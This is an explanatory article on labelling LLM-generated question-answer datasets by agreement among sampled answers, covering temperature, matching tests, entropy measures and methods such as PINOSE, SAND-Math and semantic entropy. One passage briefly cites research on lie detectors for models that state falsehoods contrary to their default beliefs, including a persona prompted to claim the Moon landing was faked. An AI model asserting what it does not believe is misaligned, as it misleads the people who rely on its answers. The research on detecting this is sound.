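# Self-Consistency of Sampled Answers as a Truth Label in LLM-Generated Question-Answer Datasets

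## What does it mean to label an answer true because a model repeats it?

A self-consistency label marks a language model's answer as true or false according to how often other answers sampled from the same model agree with it. Large language models can write far more questions and answers than people can check, and researchers who want to train or test other systems on this material first need to know which answers are right. They can decide by asking the model each question several times and counting the matching answers, which requires no expert, reference work or second model.

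Suppose a model has written the question "In what year did the Forth Bridge in Scotland open?" and a researcher asks the model that question five times, each time in a fresh conversation. If all five answers are 1890, the researcher labels 1890 true. If the answers are 1882, 1887, 1890, 1893 and 1901, no two match, and the researcher either drops the question or labels all five answers false. The bridge did open in 1890, so the dataset would lose one correct entry. Five answers of 1889 would be worse, because the dataset would then contain a false answer labeled true.

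In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. The sampled answers mostly agree in an example from *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection* by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in which a generated question asks how much of the Earth is covered with water. Most answers gave about 71 per cent and one gave a quarter. Their scheme labels an answer true if it matches most of the others and false if it is an outlier, such as "one-quarter".

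### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process. The model reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. Separate software, called the decoder, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Since every later score depends on the tokens already drawn, one different draw early in an answer can change everything that follows.

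The sampling temperature flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 1, the decoder uses the model's learned probabilities unchanged (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and lowering it favours the most likely token. At 0 the decoder always takes that token, which is called greedy decoding. Anyone who labels by agreement therefore has to sample above 0 and hold the temperature fixed, since otherwise the matches would partly reflect the temperature.

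Even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model, given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The main cause was changing server load, which alters how many requests the server processes together and therefore how the arithmetic is rounded.

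Repeating the question measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one answer, regardless of the bridge's actual date. If a model puts a probability of 0.9 on 1890, five independent draws will all give 1890 about 59 per cent of the time. If it spreads its probability evenly over five different years, five draws will all match about once in 625 attempts.

### The terms used to measure agreement

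The modal answer to a question is the one that appears most often among the sampled answers. If n of K samples give it, the agreement rate is n/K. The modal answer can be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1, so the modal answer was wrong despite an agreement rate of at least 50 per cent.

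Counting matches is easy for numbers but harder for sentences, because the labeller needs a test of semantic equivalence, which is whether two differently worded answers to the same question mean the same thing. A common test is whether each answer entails the other. This test is strict enough to count the Queens and New York City answers in the Feynman example as different, even though they are compatible, because being born in Queens entails being born in New York City but not the reverse.

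Judging the labels requires ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the model being tested. Suppose a model writes 10,000 questions, 6,000 of them pass the agreement threshold and any other filters, and 5,400 of the 6,000 modal answers labelled true are true. Coverage, the share of questions that pass, is 60 per cent. Label precision, the share of answers labelled true that are true, is 90 per cent. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and is meant to raise precision, but researchers can confirm the increase only on questions with known answers.

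Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Here confidence is how often the model repeats an answer, so in a well-calibrated model, answers with 80 per cent agreement would be correct about 80 per cent of the time. The most important failure for labelling is the self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives in all or nearly all samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define this strictly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They take the model's greedy answer, draw 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and count a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 16 are equivalent in meaning, so no agreement threshold can remove it.

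### From a voting rule to a label

Repeated sampling began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before answering, then took a majority vote over 40 sampled attempts. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 56.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, with one greedy attempt per problem and 74.4 per cent with the vote. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The greedy attempt gave the distance between the stops as 40 miles, while two sampled attempts reached the correct answer of 25 through different reasoning.

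Wang and colleagues also found that the share of attempts agreeing with the majority was highly correlated with accuracy, and they proposed low agreement as a sign of low confidence. They suggested that the method could produce training data. As they defined it, the vote works only where the answer comes from a fixed set, but they thought a good measure of whether two texts agree could extend it further.

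Developers now use agreement among sampled answers as a confidence score, for example to decide when a cheap model should pass a question to an expensive one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that this is a change of purpose, because the original vote was meant to raise accuracy and was not designed as a calibrated measure of confidence. Voting can improve accuracy on average even when agreement is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

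Within months, researchers were using the confidence score as a label. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 attempts at each training problem, kept those that ended in the most common answer, and trained the same PaLM model on them without consulting the answer key. The model's GSM8K score with a single written-out attempt rose from 56.5 to 73.5 per cent. They also had the model write new problems from ten real examples and kept only those it answered with high confidence. Training on these raised the score to 66.2 per cent. The labels were evidently right often enough to be useful, but this does not show that each label was right, and Huang and colleagues describe the most common answer as "not necessarily a correct answer". The experiment also does not show whether the smaller gain came from worse questions or from worse labels.

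*Semantic Voting* (2025) lists later methods built on the same vote. Some train a model to prefer its most common answer to its least common one, and others use the vote as a reward during training. Many papers call the result of the vote a pseudo-label, a term from older work in which a classifier labelled data for its own further training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, uses "pseudo-labels" for outputs that a model generates under a requirement of consistency. The prefix signals that the labels may be wrong, but people tend to drop it once the labels are in a column headed "true".

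Researchers often use such labels to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text) and, for example, tells true answers from false ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 20,000 generated examples labelled by agreement. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can get a high AUROC against self-consistency labels by detecting which answers the model tends to repeat, so this score does not mean the same thing as an AUROC against ground truth.

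### What the word "true" might claim

When an answer is labeled "true" because a model repeats it, the evidence is only that the model kept giving the same answer under one prompt and one temperature. Readers will naturally take the label as a claim about the world, but repetition supports that claim only if the model's repeated answers are usually correct, which is doubtful on some subjects. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of 817 questions with sourced reference answers, targets falsehoods that a model's training data makes likely. A model may repeat a misconception that people often repeat in writing.

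The label can also be read as a claim about what the model believes. Researchers can use the word "belief" without settling whether language models have minds, as long as they define it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as the stance that its ordinary assistant persona consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. The paper tests for this by sampling five responses to each question at temperature 1, with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

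This reading depends on the neutral instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues asked the same models the same factual questions under instructions such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", and collected confident statements that the government had filmed the Moon landing on a Hollywood set. Repeated sampling under that instruction could well produce high agreement, but the agreement would show only what the model tends to say in that role. What is true, what the model believes and what it tends to say can therefore differ even on a simple question. If a model answers "Sydney" every time a neutral prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the answer correctly records the model's default belief, even though the capital is Canberra.

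The label might also mean that the question is well posed and has one definite answer. Samples may disagree because the question is flawed, not because the model lacks knowledge. "When was the treaty signed?" names no treaty, so five different dates could each be correct for some treaty. Samples may also agree on a flawed question, since a model may assume the same famous treaty every time. The question therefore needs separate checks. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) banned pronouns from its generated questions, so a question had to name "Harvard University" instead of using "it". One model then assessed each question for clarity, and another answered it without seeing the reasoning behind the expected answer. A question was kept only if that model's answer matched the expected one.

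Questions written by experts can have the same fault. In tests on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Ding found that a minority of items appeared ambiguous or mislabelled. On one of them, the models consistently gave an answer that differed from the official key. In such a case, the key may be wrong and the repeated answer right.

### Why generated questions invite this method

A question that a model has just written has no answer key, unlike most questions from an examination or a quiz book. If the model also supplies an answer, that answer is one more sample from the same source. Agreement among sampled answers can serve as the truth label instead because, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes, it requires no reference answers. It also scales easily. Zhang and colleagues needed people to write only a set of seed questions, and a single small model,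 Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, did the rest of the writing, answering and comparing.

The established alternative is human annotation, in which people check each answer against what they know or can look up. Zhang and colleagues describe it as labour-intensive and argue that probes trained on human labels transfer poorly to unfamiliar kinds of questions. Agreement among a model's answers could replace human labels in training, but it could not show how good a replacement it was. To evaluate their method, they therefore had annotators compare 1,000 answers from each of three question sets with the published ones.

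Retrieval is an easier way to get independent evidence. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and a person or a model decides whether they support the answer. This works well for facts that reliable documents state plainly, but fails when the collection lacks the relevant information or is out of date. The decision about whether a passage supports the answer can also be wrong.

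A stronger model can also judge the answers. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a question, a response and a possible reference answer, had it return "True", "False" or "Uncertain", and used manual checks for the uncertain cases. This method depends heavily on the reference answer, which a newly generated question doesn't have. Without one, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, and there is no stronger judge for answers from the most capable model available.

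These methods can be combined, and the combination depends on what the label is supposed to mean. Human annotation, retrieval and an outside judge all provide evidence about whether an answer is true, but none of them shows which answer the model would consistently give. Von Klinski and colleagues needed both because they wanted to study models that contradict what they demonstrably know. They used repeated sampling to establish the model's default belief and a judge model to compare answers with the ground truth. The first author then checked the labels by hand. The team discarded questions where the model's default answer disagreed with the ground truth.

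## How is a question-answer dataset built and labelled this way?

Building such a dataset usually takes six steps.

1. Generate questions. The builder shows a model some example questions, a topic name or a passage of text and asks for new questions. For their generated arithmetic problems, Huang and colleagues joined several real problems in random order and let PaLM continue the list. Builders generally want questions with one definite answer. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 182 factual questions but did not label them by agreement, the prompt banned yes/no questions, and a filter rejected any question that did not open with one of seven approved phrases. The ban would suit agreement labelling too, because two blind guesses at a yes/no question match half the time.
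2. Sample several answers to each question. Some builders also vary the wording of the prompt.
3. Compare the answers, by exact match or by a test of meaning.
4. Apply a threshold, such as more than half the answers or all of them. *MILES* (2026), a method in which a model stores and reuses lessons from its own attempts, gives some evidence that this helps. On every benchmark tested, the labels that passed its agreement threshold were more accurate than the majority answers to the full set of questions.
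5. Filter what remains. Builders remove duplicates and questions that resemble a published test. Some also remove questions that are too easy, or very short answers, which can match by chance.
6. Assign the labels. The agreed answer becomes "true".

Builders differ most in how they handle disagreement among the sampled answers. They can label the minority answers false, turn the amount of agreement into a score, or drop the question.

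### Labelling minority answers false

The published scheme closest to these steps is PINOSE, which Zhang and colleagues used to train a probe on Llama 2's answers to its own questions. The probe takes Llama 2's activations as input.

Each prompt for new questions listed five human-written seed questions, such as "who played the father in sound of music?", with a blank sixth line for the model to fill. The new questions then joined the pool of seeds. This adds variety, but it also means the model can imitate a badly formed question in later prompts.

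Llama 2 answered each question nine times at temperature 1. For each answer, the software picked one of five prompts at random, ranging from the bare question to a request for a concise single sentence. Zhang and colleagues define k as the number of answers and N as the number of rounds of comparison, but they swap the letters in their implementation paragraph, giving N as 9 and k as 7. Their later experiments on both settings confirm the original definitions, so the dataset used nine answers and seven rounds.

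In the comparison step, the model judged each answer against the other eight and returned "consistent", "neutral" or "non-consistent". Each prompt included three worked examples drawn at random from a set of 16. The model made every comparison seven times with different examples, which was meant to give a more reliable result than a single verdict. If each of the nine answers is compared separately with each of the other eight, one question requires 504 verdicts.

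In one worked example, an answer that puts the Chilean city of Viña del Mar about 120 kilometres west of Santiago counts as consistent with an answer that puts it the same distance to the northwest. In another, two answers place the constellation Taurus in the southeastern and the eastern sky, and they count as contradictory. Both could be right, because the position of Taurus changes with the hour and the season. The scheme therefore records a fault in the question as a disagreement about the facts.

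Zhang and colleagues turn the verdicts into labels through two rounds of voting. The seven verdicts on each pair decide the result of that comparison, and the eight results then decide whether the answer is labelled true or false. Neutral verdicts count as abstentions. They discard a case as controversial if no verdict wins more than half the votes.

This rule is stricter than a simple majority because each answer is compared only with the other eight. If five of the nine samples give the same answer, each of the five matches four of the other eight, which is exactly half, so none of them gets a label. If every comparison has a clear result, an answer must appear in at least six of the nine samples to be labelled true.

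The probe is a two-layer network that reads the activations at the last token of the answer, halfway up the model's 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the 20,000 labelled answers, then tested it on Llama 2's human-marked answers to three published question sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ. The AUROC scores below therefore measure the probe's performance against ground truth.

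| Method | Source of labels | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINOSE | Agreement among generated answers | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.833 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | None | 0.774 | 0.769 | 0.774 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | None | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.725 |
| SAPLMA | People | 0.697 | 0.693 | 0.756 |
| RepE | People | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.655 |

SelfCheckGPT has no training stage. It samples nine answers every time it checks one, and compares them using either a separate entailment model or the language model itself. This took about 2.5 seconds per answer on Natural Questions. PINOSE does its sampling once, while building the dataset, and its probe was more accurate and took 0.024 seconds per answer.

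The comparison with SAPLMA and RepE, which learn from human labels, is harder to interpret. Both learned from standalone statements in the True-False dataset but were tested on answers to questions. When Zhang and colleagues tested on statements instead, SAPLMA beat PINOSE by 0.902 to 0.866. Because the methods differed in both the source of their labels and the kind of training text, the comparison does not show that agreement labels are better than human ones. Testing that would require human labels on the same generated questions, which Zhang and colleagues did not collect.

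No one checked a sample of the 20,000 labels against known answers, so the label precision, or share of labels that are correct, is unknown. The probe's scores are indirect evidence that the labels carry information about truth, since a probe trained on random labels would have an AUROC of around 0.5. But label precision can't be calculated from an AUROC of 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues also reused the questions, answers and labels from the 7-billion-parameter model to train probes for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. The probes scored 0.811 and 0.813 on Natural Questions, and the scores barely changed when the researchers used those larger or newer models for the comparison step instead.

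### Turning agreement into a score

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models to make fewer factual errors. They only needed to rank one text above another, so they never had to decide whether a particular answer was true.

Llama 1 first wrote ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 200 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 then split every text into single claims and turned each claim into a question. Each question had to make clear what kind of answer was needed. For the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, the right question is "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question were only "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a model might answer "the cello" in some samples and "basketball" in others, and the low agreement would not show whether it could name the instrument.

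Llama 1 then answered each question 20 times, and software grouped the matching answers. Each claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, and each text's score was the average over its claims. For every two texts written from the same prompt, the higher-scoring one was the preferred text. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 preferences. Tian and colleagues trained the models on these with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text of each pair.

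The procedure doesn't check whether the claim matches the modal answer, so a false claim can score high. An example biography in the paper calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist. If 19 of 20 sampled answers to the instrument question are "cello", that false claim scores 0.95. The score measures how consistently the model answers the question that a claim raises. It can still be useful over a whole biography, since a text scores lower when it contains many details on which the model's answers vary.

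The results were good for biographies and uneven for medicine. In biographies, 84.6 per cent of Llama 2's facts were correct when it was trained on agreement scores, compared with 70.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Errors fell from 5.2 to 2.1 per biography, while correct facts fell only from 12.2 to 11.3. On medical questions, Llama 2 improved from 63.5 to 70.4 per cent, but Llama 1 improved only from 63.0 to 64.2 per cent and made slightly more errors per answer.

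Tian and colleagues also trained a version on preferences from an automated check against Wikipedia, which did better in all four of these comparisons. This Wikipedia version produced the paper's best-known figures, error rates 58 per cent lower for biographies and 40 per cent lower for medical answers than those of Llama 2's chat model. By the same calculation, the agreement version's error rates were 39 and 19 per cent lower. Part of the difference between the versions may come from the evaluation, which scored both with the same Wikipedia check that had supplied the Wikipedia version's training preferences.

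Writing proper questions made the model's biographies much more accurate. Tian and colleagues also tried a simpler variant that skipped the questions and had the model refill the names in its original sentences. The share of correct facts in biographies was 84.0 per cent with questions and 69.3 per cent without them, while in medicine the two variants tied.

### Dropping questions without agreement

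Manem, Brahma and colleagues (2025), at the chipmaker AMD, used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write the problems for *SAND-Math*. In each prompt, they named two branches of mathematics and asked for an olympiad-level problem whose answer was a single non-negative integer, which makes the answers easy to compare. They wanted problems with worked solutions, for which a wrong answer is of little use, so they dropped every problem on which the sampled solutions disagreed.

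Manem and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 23,437 problems, each with a solution, because they thought that writing both together would keep the problems solvable. They then set those solutions aside and had the model solve each problem twice more at a temperature of 0.6. They kept a problem only if both new solutions ended in the same answer. This test is lenient, because an answer that the model reaches on only 30 per cent of its attempts still comes up twice in a row 9 per cent of the time. The first solution could have served as a third vote without any further sampling.

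The agreement test kept 17,578 problems, which is 75 per cent (the main text gives 74 and an appendix 85). Later filters cut the set by half:

| Filter | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Two solutions agree | 17,578 |
| Remove near-duplicates and problems close to the tests | 16,281 |
| Remove problems that a smaller model solves | 9,211 |
| Remove problems that resemble web pages | 8,842 |

The smaller model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Manem and colleagues intended to train on the result. Removing the problems it could already solve makes sense for training, but it can raise the share of wrong labels. Because the agreed answer is the only answer key, if it is wrong and Qwen solves the problem correctly, the attempt counts as a failure and the problem stays. If 5 per cent of the 16,281 agreed answers were wrong and Qwen never made the same mistake, all of those roughly 814 problems would survive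 the filter and make up nearly 9 per cent of the 9,211 that remained. Manem and colleagues give no figure for label precision, so the real share could be higher or lower.

Agreement also cannot guarantee that a problem has only one answer. One generated problem that Manem and colleagues print as a starting point for harder versions involves a bag of red and blue balls. The probability of drawing two reds with replacement is 1/4, the probability of drawing at least one red is 3/4, and the task is to find how many balls the bag contains. Both probabilities follow from half the balls being red, so any even number fits, but two solutions could easily agree on 2.

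The dataset was useful despite these weaknesses. Qwen scored 44.5 per cent on the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, after training on 817 human-curated problems. Adding 500 SAND-Math problems raised its score to 48.9 per cent, slightly more than the 47.7 per cent from adding 500 problems from OpenR1, a collection of existing problems.

### The same nine answers under each rule

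The table applies the three treatments of disagreement to the same hypothetical example, in which a model answers one question nine times and every comparison has a clear result. It uses all nine answers for the SAND-Math rule, although Manem and colleagues sampled only two.

| Nine answers | PINOSE | Tian and colleagues | SAND-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 9 true | 1.00 | Keep |
| Six alike, three alike | 6 true, 3 false | 0.67 | Drop |
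| Five alike, four alike | 5 unlabelled, 4 false | 0.56 | Drop |
| All different | 9 false | 0.11 | Drop |

Only the PINOSE rule produces answers labelled false, which a probe needs to learn the difference between true and false. Its false labels are less risky than its true ones. If a question has one correct answer and all nine answers contradict each other, at most one can be right, so at least eight of the nine false labels are correct. When all nine answers agree, the nine true labels are either all right or all wrong. The worst case is a six-to-three split in which the minority is right, because then every label is wrong.

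Errors therefore cluster by question, and the number of labels overstates the amount of evidence. At nine labels per question, 20,000 labels could come from as few as 2,223 questions. Anyone who checks label precision on a sample should draw whole questions at random, because nine answers to one question may amount to a single observation.

A graded score avoids a sharp break between five matching answers and six, but it gives the user values such as 0.56 and 0.67 without a rule for which count as true. Those values are enough to rank two biographies but not to label answers. Dropping low-agreement questions gives the cleanest set of true answers, but it disproportionately removes questions the model finds hard. The remaining dataset is easier than the full set, so a model's accuracy on it will overstate its accuracy on the full set.

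### Datasets built in 2026

More recent builders also discard questions on which a model agrees with itself completely. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) starts from topic names alone, such as "Abstract Algebra". A small Gemma 4 model from Google writes a question, a line of reasoning and a candidate answer in one pass. The model then solves the question in a fresh context, without its earlier reasoning, rewords the question and solves it again. The question stays only if both solutions match the candidate answer. Because the model solves both versions at a low temperature, this test relies more on the fresh context and new wording than on random sampling. It can catch a question whose answer depends on incidental wording.

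A second filter works in the opposite direction. The model in training answers the question several times, and Sick and colleagues discard the question if every answer matches the candidate answer, reasoning that the model has little left to learn from it. As with SAND-Math's difficulty filter, the discarded questions are probably the ones with the most reliable labels.

Sick and colleagues limit the damage by using the generated answer as a hint that the model does not have to copy. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the question with the generated answer and reasoning. Another copy, the student, sees only the question, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the smaller of their two models scored 37.5 per cent before training. Training raised this to 42.7 per cent with unfiltered questions, 45.4 per cent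 with the first filter and 47.7 per cent with both filters. These gains show that the filters select useful questions, but not that they select correct answers, and Sick and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors still get through.

Labels can also get worse as a dataset grows. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model against each other in rounds, with one writing questions for the other to solve. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), R-Zero's label accuracy fell from 79 to 63 per cent. In VisPlay, a similar scheme for questions about images, estimated accuracy fell from 72 to 61 per cent over three rounds. VisPlay rewards the question writer most when the solver is most uncertain, so training steers the dataset towards questions on which agreement is low.

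One remedy is to control the difficulty of the questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the two-copy design but gives the question writer a few human-written examples, and it selects questions of medium difficulty, judged by the solver's estimated success rate. Another remedy is to postpone labelling uncertain answers. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), consistent answers are labelled immediately, the model re-examines answers that fail the consistency check, and the most uncertain questions are left for a later round of training.

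Postponing a question relies on the assumption that if the model's answers agree in a later round, it has learned to answer the question. But training on agreed answers may also simply make the model's answers more uniform. Huang and colleagues found that after PaLM had trained on its own majority answers, voting worked best at a temperature of 1.2, up from 0.7. They believed this was because training had narrowed the range of the model's outputs. A question that failed the agreement test in the first round could then pass in the third without the model having learned anything about it.

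## How is agreement measured, and what do temperature and sample count change?

Dataset builders use a count of matching answers to decide whether to drop a disputed question, score it or label the minority answers false. For the same model and question, that count can vary widely with the test for a match, the sampling temperature and the number of samples.

### When two answers count as the same

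The simplest test of agreement is exact match. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) converted all answers to lower case, removed punctuation and then required identical text. This works well for numbers and single names, but it typically understates agreement by separating answers that differ only in wording, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy". The effect can be small for short answers. When Cole and colleagues instead used a model trained to judge whether answers were equivalent, their confidence scores did not meaningfully improve.

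For sentences, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed two-way entailment in *Semantic Uncertainty*, under which two answers agree if each implies the other. Their software joins the question to each answer, because "Paris" alone implies nothing about France. DeBERTa, a small language model trained to compare sentences, then labels each direction "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". On 300 hand-labelled answers, the test was right 92.7 per cent of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5 per cent for CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

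Two-way entailment typically goes wrong when one answer is more precise than the other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The software counted these answers as disagreeing, though a person would probably see no disagreement.

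For claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule. Two answers matched if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would group "Queens" with "New York City", but it also matches "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which contradict each other. If the software compares each new answer with only the first member of each group, as theirs does, the groups depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

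A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first entailed the second. They preferred it to DeBERTa for these answers because its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters. A judge asked only whether two answers "mean the same" has no fixed standard, and it typically errs by treating similar but different answers as equivalent. For example, the cancer drug sotorasib targets the mutant protein KRAS G12C, but a model may sometimes answer KRAS G12D, and a lenient judge could group the two answers together.

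Treating equivalent answers as different mostly reduces coverage, because good questions then fail the agreement threshold. In a scheme such as PINOSE, which labels minority answers false, it also mislabels some correct answers. Treating different answers as equivalent is worse for label precision, because a wrong answer can then be labeled "true" along with a right one.

### Three measures of the same answers

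Once the answers are sorted into groups, the builder can summarise them in several ways. The agreement rate depends only on the largest group, while pairwise agreement is the share of all possible pairs of answers that match. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. It is calculated by multiplying each group's share of the answers by the natural logarithm of that share, adding up the results and reversing the sign, which gives a value in nats. Entropy is 0 when all the answers match and highest when no two do.

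Suppose ten answers split into groups of seven, two and one. The agreement rate is 7/10, or 0.70. Ten answers make 45 pairs. Of these, 21 match within the group of seven and one matches within the group of two, so pairwise agreement is 22/45, or 0.49. The groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 nats to the entropy, for a total of 0.80 nats.

| Split of ten answers | Agreement rate | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (nats) |
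|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 7, 3 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The measures can rank questions differently. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than a 7, 2, 1 split, so it counts as more certain, although only the 7, 2, 1 split has a majority answer. Entropy is also calculated for the question as a whole, so a builder who uses it still has to pick the modal answer as the true one.

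Published "consistency" scores may also differ in other ways. Cole and colleagues counted the samples that matched the greedy answer rather than the modal one. For the 7, 2, 1 split, their score is 0.70 if the greedy answer belongs to the largest group but 0.20 if it belongs to the group of two. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, divide the entropy by its maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.65 for the same split.

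### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Researchers developed these techniques mainly to detect false statements, not to label datasets. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write short biographies, and annotators marked 1,908 of the sentences for accuracy. The team drew 20 more samples for each biography at a temperature of 1 and compared every original sentence with them. They reasoned that the other samples would tend to repeat a fact the model had learned and contradict a detail it had hallucinated.

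SelfCheckGPT tests five ways of comparing a sentence with sampled answers, based on shared words, similarity of word representations, generated quiz questions, entailment, and a prompt asking a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. The prompt was best at finding inaccurate sentences, scoring 93.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with the share of errors found, against 92.5 for entailment. Random guessing scored 73.0, because about 73 per cent of the sentences contained an error.

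Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, entropy calculated over meanings instead of wordings. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats, which suggests the model is quite unsure, but grouping the two Paris answers cuts it to 0.33. On TriviaQA, with ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Counting the distinct meanings instead gave 0.79. The model produced an average of 3.9 meanings on questions it got wrong and 1.9 on questions it got right.

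In a *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on newer models. They sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 to measure entropy and graded one more, sampled at 0.1, as right or wrong. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations and known answers. A version of semantic entropy that used only the number of answers in each meaning group did about as well as the full method, which also uses token probabilities, so builders can apply it to models that return only text. The method detects answers that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample, but Farquhar and colleagues say it does not help with consistent errors.

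Both methods are now standard points of comparison, and neither is clearly the best. Bouchard and Chauhan's open-source toolkit includes semantic entropy, exact match, and a non-contradiction score similar to SelfCheckGPT's entailment version. In their tests on six question sets, semantic entropy and the non-contradiction score, which both use entailment models, tended to beat the other measures of agreement, but the ranking varied by set. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 measures on 539 clear questions and five models. Semantic entropy came sixth with 0.589, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 is ideal. Semantic density, a related measure, came first with 0.644.

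### What temperature changes

To apply a temperature T, the decoder raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has two possible single-token answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, so the odds are 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, and doubling it reduces them to their square root, 2 to 1.

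| Temperature | Probability of the leading answer | Chance that five samples all give it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 13% |

Every row uses the same model, but a rule that requires five matching answers keeps this question about three times in four at the lowest temperature and about one time in eight at the highest. An agreement threshold can't be interpreted without knowing the temperature, so builders use a single temperature for the whole dataset.

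Temperature can change which answer is most common. Suppose a model is asked what year the Forth Bridge opened, and it gives a probability of 0.4 to "1889" and 0.2 to each of three wordings of 1890, the correct year. Suppose also that the first token determines which wording it gives. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 1890 with a total probability of 0.6. At 0.5, the probability of "1889" rises to 0.57, so the wrong year becomes the most common answer, and greedy decoding gives it every time. The same can happen when a model reasons before it answers. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines an answer's probability as the summed probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in it. A low temperature favours the most likely line of reasoning, which may not lead to the most likely answer.

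Other decoder settings also affect agreement. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but restricted each draw to the 50 most likely tokens and to the smallest set whose probabilities added up to at least 0.9. A cut-off of 0.75 would exclude the less likely answer in the 0.8 and 0.2 example, so every sample would agree.

Measurements confirm that the effect is large in small models. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same four-option questions ten times at each of three temperatures and counted the questions on which at least nine of the ten answers matched.

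| Questions with at least nine matching answers | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models (2 to 8 billion parameters), average | 69% | 46% | 32% |
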